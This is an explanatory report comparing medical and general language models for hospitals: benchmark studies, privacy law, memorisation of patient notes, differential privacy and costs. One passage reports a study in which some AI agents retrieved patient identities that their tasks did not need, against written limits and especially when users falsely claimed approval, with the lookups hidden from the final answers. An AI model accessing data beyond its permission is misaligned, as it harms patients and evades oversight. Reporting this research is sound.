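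Aloe scored higher than Llama in the two approaches that supplied reports one by one, by 14 points in one and 5 in the other. The paper says that Aloe "consistently outperforms" Llama, but in its results Aloe scored 9 or 10 points lower in the first two approaches, where the model had to read or write long texts. Forgetting could explain this pattern, though the study did not test for it. General models can also follow instructions poorly. Mistral-7B, for example, gave up to 98 badly formatted answers.

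Fine-tuning for the task itself did not help. The best language model in the study was the smaller general model Gemma-3-12B, with 79% accuracy, close to the 82% of a system built mostly on hand-written rules. Domingo-Aldama and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B on about 1,300 labelled examples from the same health service. It made no more format errors, but its accuracy fell to 69%. They tried only a few training settings, so better ones might have avoided the loss.

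A hospital can prevent format errors by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the allowed labels, as Lang1's developers did, instead of reading a written reply. However, this does not restore any other ability the model lost in training.

### Using a document that may be wrong

Zhang, Bornet and colleagues scored their models by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Their test has 920 cases built from 81 health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. They asked each question without a document, with a web page that gave the correct answer, with one that gave the wrong answer, and with both pages in either order. The table shows the models' accuracy.

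| Model | No document | Correct page | Wrong page | Correct, then wrong | Wrong, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Meditron3-8B (medical) | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B (medical) | 83.8% | 87.6% | 41.5% | 70.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |

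The two Llama-based models were within 3 points of each other on every exam set, but the medical one was 21 points better at using a correct page. Both small general models did worse with the correct page than with no page. The pages averaged over 2,300 words and came after the question, so the general models may have handled the long text badly. Even so, a hospital that uses retrieval would miss a large benefit of medical training if it tested the models only on exam questions.

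When given the wrong page, the medically trained Meditron3-8B was 23 points more accurate than Llama, but Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B, also medically trained, was 13 points less accurate than Qwen. The prompt told the models to answer from the page, so a model that gave the wrong answer was following its instructions. A hospital whose search tool sometimes finds an outdated guideline would want a model that answers correctly despite it, but a cancer registry would want one that reports the stage exactly as the pathologist wrote it.

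These gaps are less certain than they would be with 920 independent cases, because the same 81 questions recur with different pages. The correct answer was also "no" in 73.5% of cases, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored higher than Llama did when given the correct page. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, used documents better than any of the small models, medical or not.

### Medical images

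Medical training also seems to help small models with difficult cases that include images. *MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses published cases with an average of eight images each, including scans, microscope slides and heart tracings. In 398 English cases, the models chose the final diagnosis from a list of close alternatives.

| Model | Parameters | Training | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
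| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | General | 33.9% |
| Lingshu | 7 billion | Medical, from Qwen2.5-VL | 36.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 7 billion | Medical, from Qwen2.5-VL | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | General, newer | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Undisclosed | General | 64.6% |
| Senior physicians | | | 72.1% |

The two medical models beat the general model they came from by 12 and 19 cases. But the next general Qwen model, at almost the same size, did at least as well as either. Medical training can only start once a general model exists, so medical versions tend to lag behind. A hospital may therefore gain as much by switching to the newest general model as by choosing a medical version of an older one.

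Chen and colleagues also report that medical models beat all the general ones in heart and lung medicine. The medical models averaged 64.1%, compared with 60.0% for the closed commercial models and 46.2% for open general models about ten times their size. These averages could come from as few as 13 cases (the three medical models, for example, would have given 25 correct answers out of 39), which would be too few to show that medical training suits one specialty better than another.

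### Frontier models against OpenEvidence and UpToDate

Doctors with a question are more likely to use a commercial service than to pick a 7-billion-parameter model themselves. Two such services, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, search medical literature and write an answer for clinicians. In December 2025, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues reported in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* that frontier models did better than both. *Nature Medicine* published a much revised version in June 2026, with newer models and a test that physicians graded.

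The revised study compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with the two services on 500 MedQA questions, 500 health conversations from HealthBench, and 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had asked the hospital group's own secure GPT service. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the general models outperformed the two services on all three sets.

The test on real questions is the most informative part. Twelve physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, with three physicians scoring each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The team also tested Google's AI Overview, the free summary that appears above search results. The journal's *Peer Review File* gives the average scores and a count of the faults raters noted in low-scoring answers.

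| System | Average score (1–4) | Faults noted | Safety-critical omissions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 21 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 19 | 4 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 33 | 8 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 52 | 12 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 20 | 3 |

UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 6% for AI Overview and 1% to 3% for the others. These refusals may explain much of its low average score. If each refusal was scored as 1, the answers it did give averaged about 3.7, as good as Gemini's. UpToDate also did about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude on the fault counts, which exclude refusals. Having to look elsewhere for an answer is a nuisance for a doctor, but a different problem from getting bad advice.

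OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues take this to mean that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge". The raters' notes only partly support this interpretation. They record 13 disorganised answers from OpenEvidence, but also 15 incomplete ones and 12 that left out something critical to safety. Notes were optional, and the team sorted them into categories afterwards, so the counts are only a rough guide.

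The team found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or hallucinations (made-up statements). This is weak evidence that they are equally safe, because harmful answers were rare and 100 questions are too few to reveal a modest difference in how often they occur.

The raters often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.10 to 0.20. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, and the raters agreed more on whether an answer was acceptable (a score of 3 or 4). The averages are more stable than single scores because each is based on 300 ratings for each quality. All 12 physicians rated the frontier models above the two medical services overall.

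### What the critics said

The journal's reviewers objected most strongly to the two public tests, MedQA and HealthBench, whose questions may have been in the frontier models' training data. OpenAI had developed HealthBench, and in the first version of the study OpenAI's GPT-4.1 alone graded the HealthBench answers, including those from OpenAI's GPT-5. The team replaced it with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the three general models being tested. One reviewer replied that this was still somewhat circular, and the team agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as its main evidence.

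The systems also answered the public tests at different times. The frontier models' answers dated from February 2026, but those from OpenEvidence and UpToDate dated from September to November 2025. All six systems answered the 100 real questions in February, which is another reason to give those results more weight.

MedQA has since become too easy to show which of these systems is better. Healthtech Analytics' *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that OpenEvidence later ran a test on 660 MedQA questions. Its new model, Darwin, got all of them right, while Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash each missed between two and six.

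Reviewers also objected that the systems had not been tested under the same conditions. The researchers sent questions to the general models through an API, a direct connection for software, but had to copy the medical services' answers from web pages, which can shorten an answer or change its layout. The researchers replied that the medical services offered no public API, and that doctors see the web version anyway. They declined to match the length and format of the answers, because these affect how useful an answer is.

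OpenEvidence, valued at $17 billion according to AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'*, asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the study and accused its authors of hiding a conflict of interest. The company says the researchers had asked for access to its API to build a competing product at their hospital, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed the relevant interests as required. If the company's account is right, its refusal helps explain the unequal access that reviewers complained about.

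UpToDate's owners called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. The team published its scoring guide and some sample questions, but not all 100. Keeping the questions private made it very unlikely that any model had trained on them, but also prevents outsiders from checking the answers. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who took no part in the study, thought physicians might have favoured the general models partly because those models write more fluently. She still found the real questions among the most convincing parts of the study.

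### The study that found the opposite

Within weeks, a preprint reported the opposite ranking. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June. They asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialty. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

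Their main measure is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

Physicians preferred OpenEvidence for accuracy in 45.0% of its comparisons with GPT-5.5, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7% and called the rest ties, giving OpenEvidence a win difference of about 30 points. Averaged over its three rivals, OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 24.7 points, compared with −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence's lead was larger for clinical usefulness (29.6 points) and source quality (38.8 points).

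OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection for this study, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the authors work for the company, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which. They also released every question, answer and rating, which the New York team did not do.

The sample of physicians is a bigger worry than the analysis. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and the 1.8% who responded may have had a different opinion of such tools from the rest. About half of those who finished had OpenEvidence accounts and might have recognised its style. But physicians without accounts also preferred it on accuracy, by 22.6 points compared with 33.8 among account holders. Its lead shrank to 14.1 points on HealthBench questions, which did not come from OpenEvidence's users.

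Answer length explains some of GPT-5.5's poor result. Its answer was shorter in 83% of comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. In the few cases where GPT-5.5 wrote more than its rival, its win difference was slightly positive, at 2.1. OpenEvidence's lead doesn't depend on length, since it was still 17.2 points ahead when its answer was shorter.

| | *Nature Medicine* study | OpenEvidence-supported preprint |
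|---|---|---|
| Where the questions came from | A hospital group's GPT service | OpenEvidence |
| Real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians | 12 | 149, matched by specialty |
| How they judged | Scored each answer separately | Compared two answers |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Web page | API |
| Highest rated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenEvidence |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat OpenEvidence in one study and lost to it in the other, so newer general models cannot explain the difference. The source of the questions may matter more. Clinicians probably bring different questions to a chatbot than to a reference service, and each study's questions came from users of the kind of system that won. Feng and colleagues also used OpenEvidence's API to avoid the formatting and truncation faults that come from copying web pages, which could have lowered its clarity score in the New York study. OpenEvidence may also have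 improved between February and June.

The preprint also gives evidence on whether language models can replace physicians as judges. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude repeat the physicians' comparisons. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but not about the order of the others, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three models' judgements did not fix this. Kendall's tau between the combined ranking and the physicians' averaged −0.07, on a scale where 1 means two rankings match and −1 means one reverses the other.

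*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports more favourable results for models as judges. It tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and found no systematic preference for their own answers. On one set of cases, Claude agreed with physicians 82% of the time, while physicians agreed with one another 77% of the time. But no untuned model matched physicians on all five tasks, so a judge that works for one kind of question may not work for another. The HealthBench results in the *Nature Medicine* study would need a similar check against physicians' judgments before they could be strong evidence.

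### Why neither study compares small models with large ones

The headline of Dennstädt's *Medicine*, a news report on the *Nature Medicine* study, says that leading models beat "specialized small language models". The study cannot show this, because OpenEvidence and UpToDate have not disclosed which models they use. Either service could use a very large model, or a general one with medical search and instructions added. Hospitals also use both services over the internet, as they do GPT or Claude, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model that a hospital runs on its own machines would perform.

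*Peer Review File* shows that the revised paper suggests scale may matter more than medical tuning for particular tasks, but also says nobody can tell why the medical services did worse, because their design is secret. Google's two entries show how much a product's design can matter. Neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor AI Overview is a medical service, yet their scores were 0.35 points apart, a larger gap than the one between Claude and OpenEvidence.

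The same New York group built Lang1, the small model that beat far larger ones at predicting what would happen to hospital patients. They cited it in reply to a reviewer and said they did not consider specialisation useless in general. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Lang1 learned from outcomes in hospital records, while doctors' questions depend largely on published knowledge, which a general model can learn in training and a medical service can look up.

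Doctors also ask different kinds of questions. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose. For a second opinion on a tricky case, he rewords the case and asks a general model.

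## Does a small local model protect patients' privacy?

Whether patients' notes stay in the hospital depends on where the model runs, not on its size, although hospitals often choose a small model to keep them there. Just and Tan (2026), in *Ten simple rules for teaching practical AI to health data teams*, treat "small" as a claim about cost and hardware and "local" as a claim about the movement of data. A hospital that sends notes to another company's 4-billion-parameter model is using a small model that isn't local, while one with enough graphics cards can run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters without sending anything out.

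### Where a patient's note goes

Suppose a doctor wants a summary of a discharge note that gives a patient's name, date of birth and HIV status. The doctor could paste the note into a public chatbot, a cloud service under contract to the hospital, or a model running on the hospital's own server.

| Step | Public chatbot | Contracted cloud service | Hospital server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the note | Leaves the hospital under the doctor's own account | Leaves the hospital under a hospital account | Stays on the hospital's network |
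| Running the model | The chatbot company's machines hold the readable text | The provider's machines hold the readable text | The hospital's machines hold the readable text |
| Who could look at it | The company's authorised staff and suppliers | Staff and subcontractors whom the contract allows | The hospital's administrators and any firm that maintains the server |
| Copies left behind | With the company, which may also train on them, depending on its terms | With the provider for as long as the contract allows, and in the hospital's logs | In the hospital's logs and backups |

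Encryption protects a patient's note in transit, but the AI company's servers normally have to decrypt it before the model can process it. With a public chatbot, the hospital cannot control what happens to the note after that. Johns Hopkins had to alert 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded their data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026).

A local model avoids sharing a patient's note with another company, but outside companies may already hold it. Many hospitals keep their records in a system that a vendor hosts. *Oracle Health Data Breach Tally Climbs to Nearly 20 Million* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an attack on one such vendor that exposed personal and medical information. Using a model on a hospital server to summarise notes would not have protected those patients.

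### What the law asks of an outside company

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement with a company that handles identifiable health information for it (a "business associate"). The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the law, and its *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) lists ten things the agreement must contain.

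The company may use the information only as the agreement or the law allows. It must protect the data, report breaches to the hospital, hold its subcontractors to the same limits and open its records to HHS. It must help the hospital answer patients who ask to see or correct their data. When the contract ends, it must return or destroy the data if feasible. The hospital can end the contract early if the company breaks an important term. A company that misuses the data can itself face civil and sometimes criminal penalties.

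These duties apply even to a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key, because HHS still counts it as a business associate. Once the agreement is in place, a hospital may store and process patient data in the cloud, as the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth explains in *HHS Releases Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing*, but doing so without an agreement breaks the law. JD Supra's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* mentions a healthcare organisation that had to accept a corrective action plan because it had no agreement with the cloud company storing its data on more than 3,000 people.

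A hospital should check closely whether its contract lets the company de-identify patient data and what the company may then do with the result. The HHS sample contract advises the parties to specify both in an optional clause. HIPAA no longer protects data once it is de-identified, so if the hospital agrees to this without limits, the company could train models on its de-identified notes.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts health data in a special category with stricter rules. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) explains that a hospital is the "controller" when it decides why and how to use a model. The company that supplies or runs the model may be a "processor", or a joint controller if it shares in those decisions. Article 28 requires a contract with a processor. The processor may act only on the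 hospital's documented instructions, needs permission to bring in subcontractors, and must delete or return the data when the service ends. Further rules apply if the data leave the European Economic Area, which matters when the provider is American.

HIPAA and the GDPR treat notes differently once identifying details are removed. Under the most common method of de-identification, HIPAA stops protecting a note after the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and phone numbers, provided the hospital knows of no way to identify the patient from what remains. The GDPR protects a note as long as someone could still reasonably link it to a person, so a note with a code in place of the name usually remains protected.

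Running the model locally doesn't exempt a hospital from either law. The hospital still has to limit access, secure the server and, in the EU, have a lawful basis for using the data. Rules on medical devices and AI may also apply.

### Hospitals that rent models lawfully

NYU Langone, the hospital group that built Lang1, also rents large general models. In March 2023 it asked Microsoft for access to a private instance of GPT-4 on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. By August, the group had given more than 200 doctors, nurses, researchers and educators access to this HIPAA-compliant service. Its first use in patient care was to look for anticlotting and immunosuppressive drugs that a patient's notes mentioned but the medication list left out. Malhotra, Wiesenfeld and colleagues describe in *Health system-wide access to generative artificial intelligence* how the group then opened the service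 to staff widely.

NYU Langone barred staff from putting patient data into the public version of ChatGPT, which did not comply with HIPAA and stored what users submitted. NYU Langone Health's *AI in Healthcare* sets out its current rules, which depend more on the contract than on the model. Staff may use UltraVioletAI, the group's private chat tool, for patient data. They may use Microsoft's Copilot for confidential business information but not patient data, and they may not use public AI tools even for de-identified clinical research data.

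*Cerebra* (2026), a study of dementia, used GPT-4o and GPT-5 through NYU Langone's HIPAA-compliant connections and ran MedGemma on the hospital's own computing cluster. According to the trade magazine 24x7, Stanford Medicine Children's Health also uses OpenAI's models, hosted on Azure, in an internal chatbot mainly for non-clinical staff.

### Did privacy rules require a small model?

To protect patients' privacy, Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026) chose small models to extract 19 kinds of information from dental notes. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, they wrote that extraction "must run locally" because the notes contained protected health information.

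Developers often use a large commercial model to write instructions for a small one, but that can mean sending the large model examples from patients' notes. Chuang and colleagues had each small model write its own instructions. For each kind of information, the model drafted instructions, checked them against a list of criteria, revised them and tried them on labelled sentences, for up to five rounds. It repeated this to produce 20 candidate sets of instructions, and the software kept up to three of the best. The model then used these to decide whether each sentence contained the information and, if so, to extract it.

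The best system, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.864 on 1,000 notes. Four dentists still had to label the 200 notes used to develop the method, but the result shows that a hospital can adapt a small model to an unusual kind of note without sending any text outside the hospital.

Keeping the dental notes in-house was a cautious policy rather than the only legal option. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that cloud processing is possible with institutional review and contractual safeguards. Their university, UTHealth in Houston, had already given researchers a HIPAA-compliant Azure OpenAI platform, which they used for *Robust Privacy Amidst Innovation with Large Language Models* (2024).

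### What a model remembers from its training

A model that only reads a note in its prompt doesn't change its parameters, so it keeps nothing once the software clears the text. But a model fine-tuned on patients' notes can memorise parts of them and later write them out. Hospitals that train their own models take on this risk even if no data leave the building.

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to diagnose patients using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals. They then gave it the start of each record and had it continue the text. The model reproduced 3,192 identifiers: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Given the first 500 tokens of a record, it copied passages of at least 30 tokens at a rate of 28%, by the study's measure. The original Llama, which had never seen the records, scored 7%, presumably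 because notes are repetitive and use stock phrases.

Stopping the training earlier would not have solved the problem. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a medical version of Llama. Its copying from the records rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through them, but its diagnoses kept improving until the seventh.

Removing identifiers before training helps, but software can miss some. When Li and colleagues checked 200 outputs by hand, they found 30 identifiers that their detection tool had overlooked, though 23 of them were the patient's gender, which is not among HIPAA's 18 identifiers. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of substance use, that removing names and dates would have left in place.

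The Yale test assumes that an attacker already has part of the record. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, asked how much someone could learn with less. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 identifiable notes from 192 family practices. Then they gave it facts about a patient and had it write a clinical note.

Given only public facts, such as age, job and marital status, the model wrote notes that revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. When the prompt gave the patient's name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor and practice, the model copied at least one passage from the patient's real notes 96% of the time. Much of that information appears on an appointment reminder. With these prompts, the model's AUROC was 0.91 for identifying patients who had had an abortion and 0.82 for those with HIV. For similar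 patients whose notes were not in the training data, the figures were about 0.62 and 0.50, so the model had learned these facts from the notes rather than guessed them.

Several choices made this test close to a worst case. Every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the notes still contained names. The AUROCs also count only generated notes that mentioned the condition. For abortion and HIV, those averaged about a third of the notes across all the prompts tested. Template text, such as lists of normal findings, made up 36% of the copied tokens and reveals little about any patient.

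Even so, the result matters inside a hospital. A records system can stop a billing clerk from opening psychiatric notes, but a model that has memorised those notes lacks that control, so a clerk with access to both the model and the appointment list could get around the restriction. An encoder that returns only a risk of readmission is safer in this respect because it cannot write a note.

Sharing a trained model spreads the risk to everyone who downloads it. *Fine-Tuning a Local LLaMA-3 Large Language Model* (2024) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to write doctors' letters from a hospital's own records, after 58 hours of training on one workstation. The paper warns that outsiders might be able to extract patient information from the model if the hospital published it. The University of Florida trained models with billions of parameters on patient notes and did not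 release them, probably for the same reason, according to *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*

Model size affects memorisation. Li and colleagues found that a medical model with 70 billion parameters copied text from the guidelines it was trained on at about twice the rate of the 7-billion-parameter version (21.8% compared with 10.5%). This is a privacy argument for small size itself, but it applies only to training data. Small models can still leak patients' details, as those in the Yale and family-practice studies did.

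### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. In its standard form, the guarantee is

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D and D′ are two sets of notes, identical except that one has an extra note. M is the training procedure, which includes random noise, and S is any group of models it might produce. The formula means that adding or removing one note can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection.

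Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain note was in the training data. At ε = 2, and ignoring δ, studying the model could make the attacker at most 88% sure, because e² is about 7.4 and 7.4/8.4 = 0.88. The limit is 98% at ε = 4. At ε = 6 it is 99.8%, which is almost no protection. Patients with several notes can also be less protected. If the guarantee is ε = 2 for a single note, it is only ε = 6 for a patient with three notes.

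To get this guarantee, the training software calculates a separate gradient for each note. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, which limits how far any one note, however unusual, can move the parameters. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The software then adds up the gradients and adds random noise to the total before it changes the parameters. The noise hides each note's contribution but also obscures some of what the model should learn.

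*How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) measured how much accuracy is lost with differential privacy. The study trained models with 1 billion parameters to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes to discharge summaries from the Boston hospital, using 44,778 notes. It compared three private training methods at each privacy budget, with δ set to 1 in 100,000. The scores are F1, and the same model trained without differential privacy scored 0.521.

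| Private method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model directly with noise | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 |
| Train it on artificial notes from a private 3-billion-parameter model | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 |
| Distil it from two private 3-billion-parameter teachers | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 |
| Loss with the best method, compared with 0.521 | 50% | 45% | 37% |

Distillation preserves the differential privacy guarantee because the student model is never trained on real notes. It performed worst at the strictest privacy budget, where the two teacher models had to share an ε of 2 and each learned too little.

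Dufour and Duncan also tested whether an attacker could tell which notes had been in the training data. The attack did no better than guessing against the private models (AUROC 0.49 to 0.51) and reached only 0.57 against the unprotected model. For a coding model that stays inside the hospital, preventing such a weak attack does not seem worth losing more than a third of the F1 score. The risk is greater for a hospital that wants to publish a model that writes text, because the model might reproduce notes from its training data, which this attack did not test.

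### Risks from staff, software and intruders

An AI agent, a model that can use other software by itself, may look up patient details it doesn't need. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) gave five models clinical tasks that did not require patients' identities, and a tool that could retrieve them. When written rules limited the tool's use, Claude Opus 4.8 never used it for these tasks and GPT-5.5 almost never did. Two open-weight models that a hospital could run itself, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-OSS-120b, used it in 24% and 10% of trials. The rate was highest, at 43% or more, when users claimed without proof to have approval, and was at most 1.3% with a plain request. The identities often did not appear in the final answer, so a hospital would often have to check the access logs to notice the lookups.

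Medical training doesn't reliably make a model less likely to reveal personal details either. *CLINIC* (2025) put such details in models' prompts and asked indirect questions to draw them out. The general model GPT-4o-mini revealed the least, while medical models gave mixed results.

A hospital with its own server also has to defend it from intruders. Geller (2026) reports in *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* that healthcare security teams are stretched too thin to monitor all the new technology. Attackers target care providers directly. In August 2026, an attack on Park Dental Partners, a group of dental practices, interrupted care for a day and a half and exposed patient information (DysruptionHub, *Park Dental Partners canceled appointments after cyberattack*, 2026). The same month, an unauthorised party copied HCA Healthcare's files on more than 15,000 people (Bruce, *HCA data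 breach hits more than 15,000 people*, 2026).

Attacks on vendors can be far larger because one company holds data for many hospitals. The Oracle Health breach affected nearly 20 million people, and TechRadar's *More than 9.5 million patients affected by Aesto Health breach* describes an attack that affected more than two dozen client organisations. Showing that a given patient's data are safer on a hospital server would require comparing how often hospitals and vendors suffer breaches per record held, which these totals don't do. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that sensitive information is often easier to get through an ordinary data breach than by extracting it from a model.

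### How much of the privacy case is about size?

Privacy gives hospitals a real but limited reason to run models locally. A hospital that does so doesn't have to trust an outside company to follow its contract and not lose or misuse patients' notes. This helps most when the hospital can secure its own machines or cannot get acceptable terms from a provider. A hospital with a strong contract and an overstretched security team may protect patients better by using a provider's model.

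Whether a local model has to be small depends mostly on the hospital's hardware. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, is open-weight, so a hospital with several large graphics cards could run it without sending out any notes. Just and Tan also count a private cloud tenancy, a part of a cloud company's system reserved for one customer, as a possible local set-up. A hospital could run a large open-weight model there without the model's developer receiving the notes, although in the US it would still need a business associate agreement with the cloud company. Hospitals cannot download closed models such as GPT-5.5.

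The three tasks raise different privacy problems. Predicting readmission requires training on thousands of patients' notes, which favours a local encoder that can output only a number. For tumour staging, the registry can send the reports to a contracted service, or it can use an open-weight model without fine-tuning it, so the model has no patient records to memorise. The doctor can often ask the drug question without identifying the patient, by giving kidney function and current drugs but leaving out the name. The exception is a case so unusual that those details would identify the patient.

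## Which costs less money and energy?

When a hospital may lawfully use either a rented model or a local one, it can choose between them on cost. At the volumes most hospitals have, renting usually costs less, except for encoders that run on ordinary computers. A small local model needs less computing for each query, but the hospital's own server costs money even when nobody is using it, while a provider charges only for the text it processes.

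### What goes into each price

Providers charge by the token and usually charge more for output than for input:

price per query = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Suppose a provider charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Reading a 2,000-token discharge note and writing a 200-token answer costs 0.3 cents. If the model also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning first, the cost rises to 1.3 cents.

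| Cost | Rented model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Processing a query | Price per token | Electricity |
| Hardware | Included in the price | The hospital pays, in use or idle |
| Staff | Connect the model to hospital systems and manage the contract | Connect the model, then run and secure the server |
| Labelled cases for testing | Needed | Needed |
| Labelled cases for training | Only for fine-tuning | Only for fine-tuning |

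Labelling documents can cost more than the hardware, although readmission labels don't require this work. *Domain-specific versus general large language models* (Elvas and Carvalho, 2026) cites a study in which experts needed about ten minutes per document. At that speed, 10,000 pathology reports would take one person 1,667 hours, or roughly a year. A language model can label text far more cheaply, but often less well. In another cited study, GPT-3 labelled 783 legal documents for $31.30 and reached an F1 score of 0.528, compared with 0.713 for human labelling.

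### How many queries pay for a server?

The number of queries a year at which both options cost the same is

N = F / (p − c)

F is the yearly fixed cost that only the local option has, p is the price of each query to a rented model, and c is the running cost of each query to a local one. Testing costs about the same for both, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

If a server and part of an engineer's time cost $60,000 a year and a rented query costs $0.0128, a hospital running its own model would need about 4.7 million queries a year (60,000/0.0128) to break even, even if local queries cost nothing. NYU Langone discharged 29,286 patients during the four-month NYUTron trial, or about 88,000 a year, so it would have to run about 53 queries per discharge to break even.

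If a query costs as much to run locally as on a rented model, no number of queries will recover the upfront cost of the local system. This can easily happen, because a provider spreads the cost of its hardware over many customers.

### The price of a diagnosis

The $0.0128 figure comes from *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent*, by Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues (2026). They work for John Snow Labs, which develops medical models, and built a system around one of the company's models, which has 7 billion parameters. The system extracts the facts of a case, searches the literature, lists possible diagnoses, compares the evidence for each and picks one. They tested it on 915 difficult cases.

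| System | Cost of 10,000 cases | Correct diagnoses | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLens | $72 | 60.1% | 1.2 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $128 | 51.0% (an earlier version, on about half the cases) | 2.5 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $110 | 50.4% | 2.2 cents |
| DeepSeek reasoning model | $35 | 42.9% | 0.8 cents |

The local system saves $56 a year compared with Gemini, less than an hour or two of an engineer's time costs. One caption in the paper lists the saving over the rented models as $280 to $560, but the prices in the paper work out to a saving of $38 to $56 over Gemini and Claude.

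Even the $56 estimate applies only if the hospital pays for its graphics card just while the card is working. Each case takes 24,000 tokens and the card processes 1.3 to 1.5 million tokens an hour, so 10,000 cases would take about 170 hours, or 2% of the year. At the hourly rate implied by the $72, a hospital that kept the card all year would pay about $3,700, or 37 cents a case. To match Gemini's price, the card would have to be in use 56% of the time, and that excludes staff costs.

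The accuracy comparison also favours DeepLens, because the rented models got a single prompt while the small model went through five stages with a literature search. Given a single prompt, the small model scored only 24.0%. Bayeshi and colleagues suggest running a frontier model through the same stages, which would raise its price and perhaps its accuracy.

All these prices are small compared with the cost of a mistake. If a doctor spends five minutes correcting a wrong answer, and that time is worth $10, each percentage point of accuracy is worth 10 cents a case, nearly eight times what Gemini costs per case. Cost per correct answer is a poor guide on its own, because the DeepSeek model gave the cheapest correct diagnoses in the table but was wrong 57% of the time.

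### What it costs to train a model

Training Lang1-1B took about 30 days on 64 Nvidia H100 processors and cost about $180,000, according to Jiang and colleagues, who compare the cost to that of a routine IT upgrade for a large health system. This works out at $3.91 per processor per hour, so the figure probably covers processor rental but not the wages of the people who prepared the notes and ran the training.

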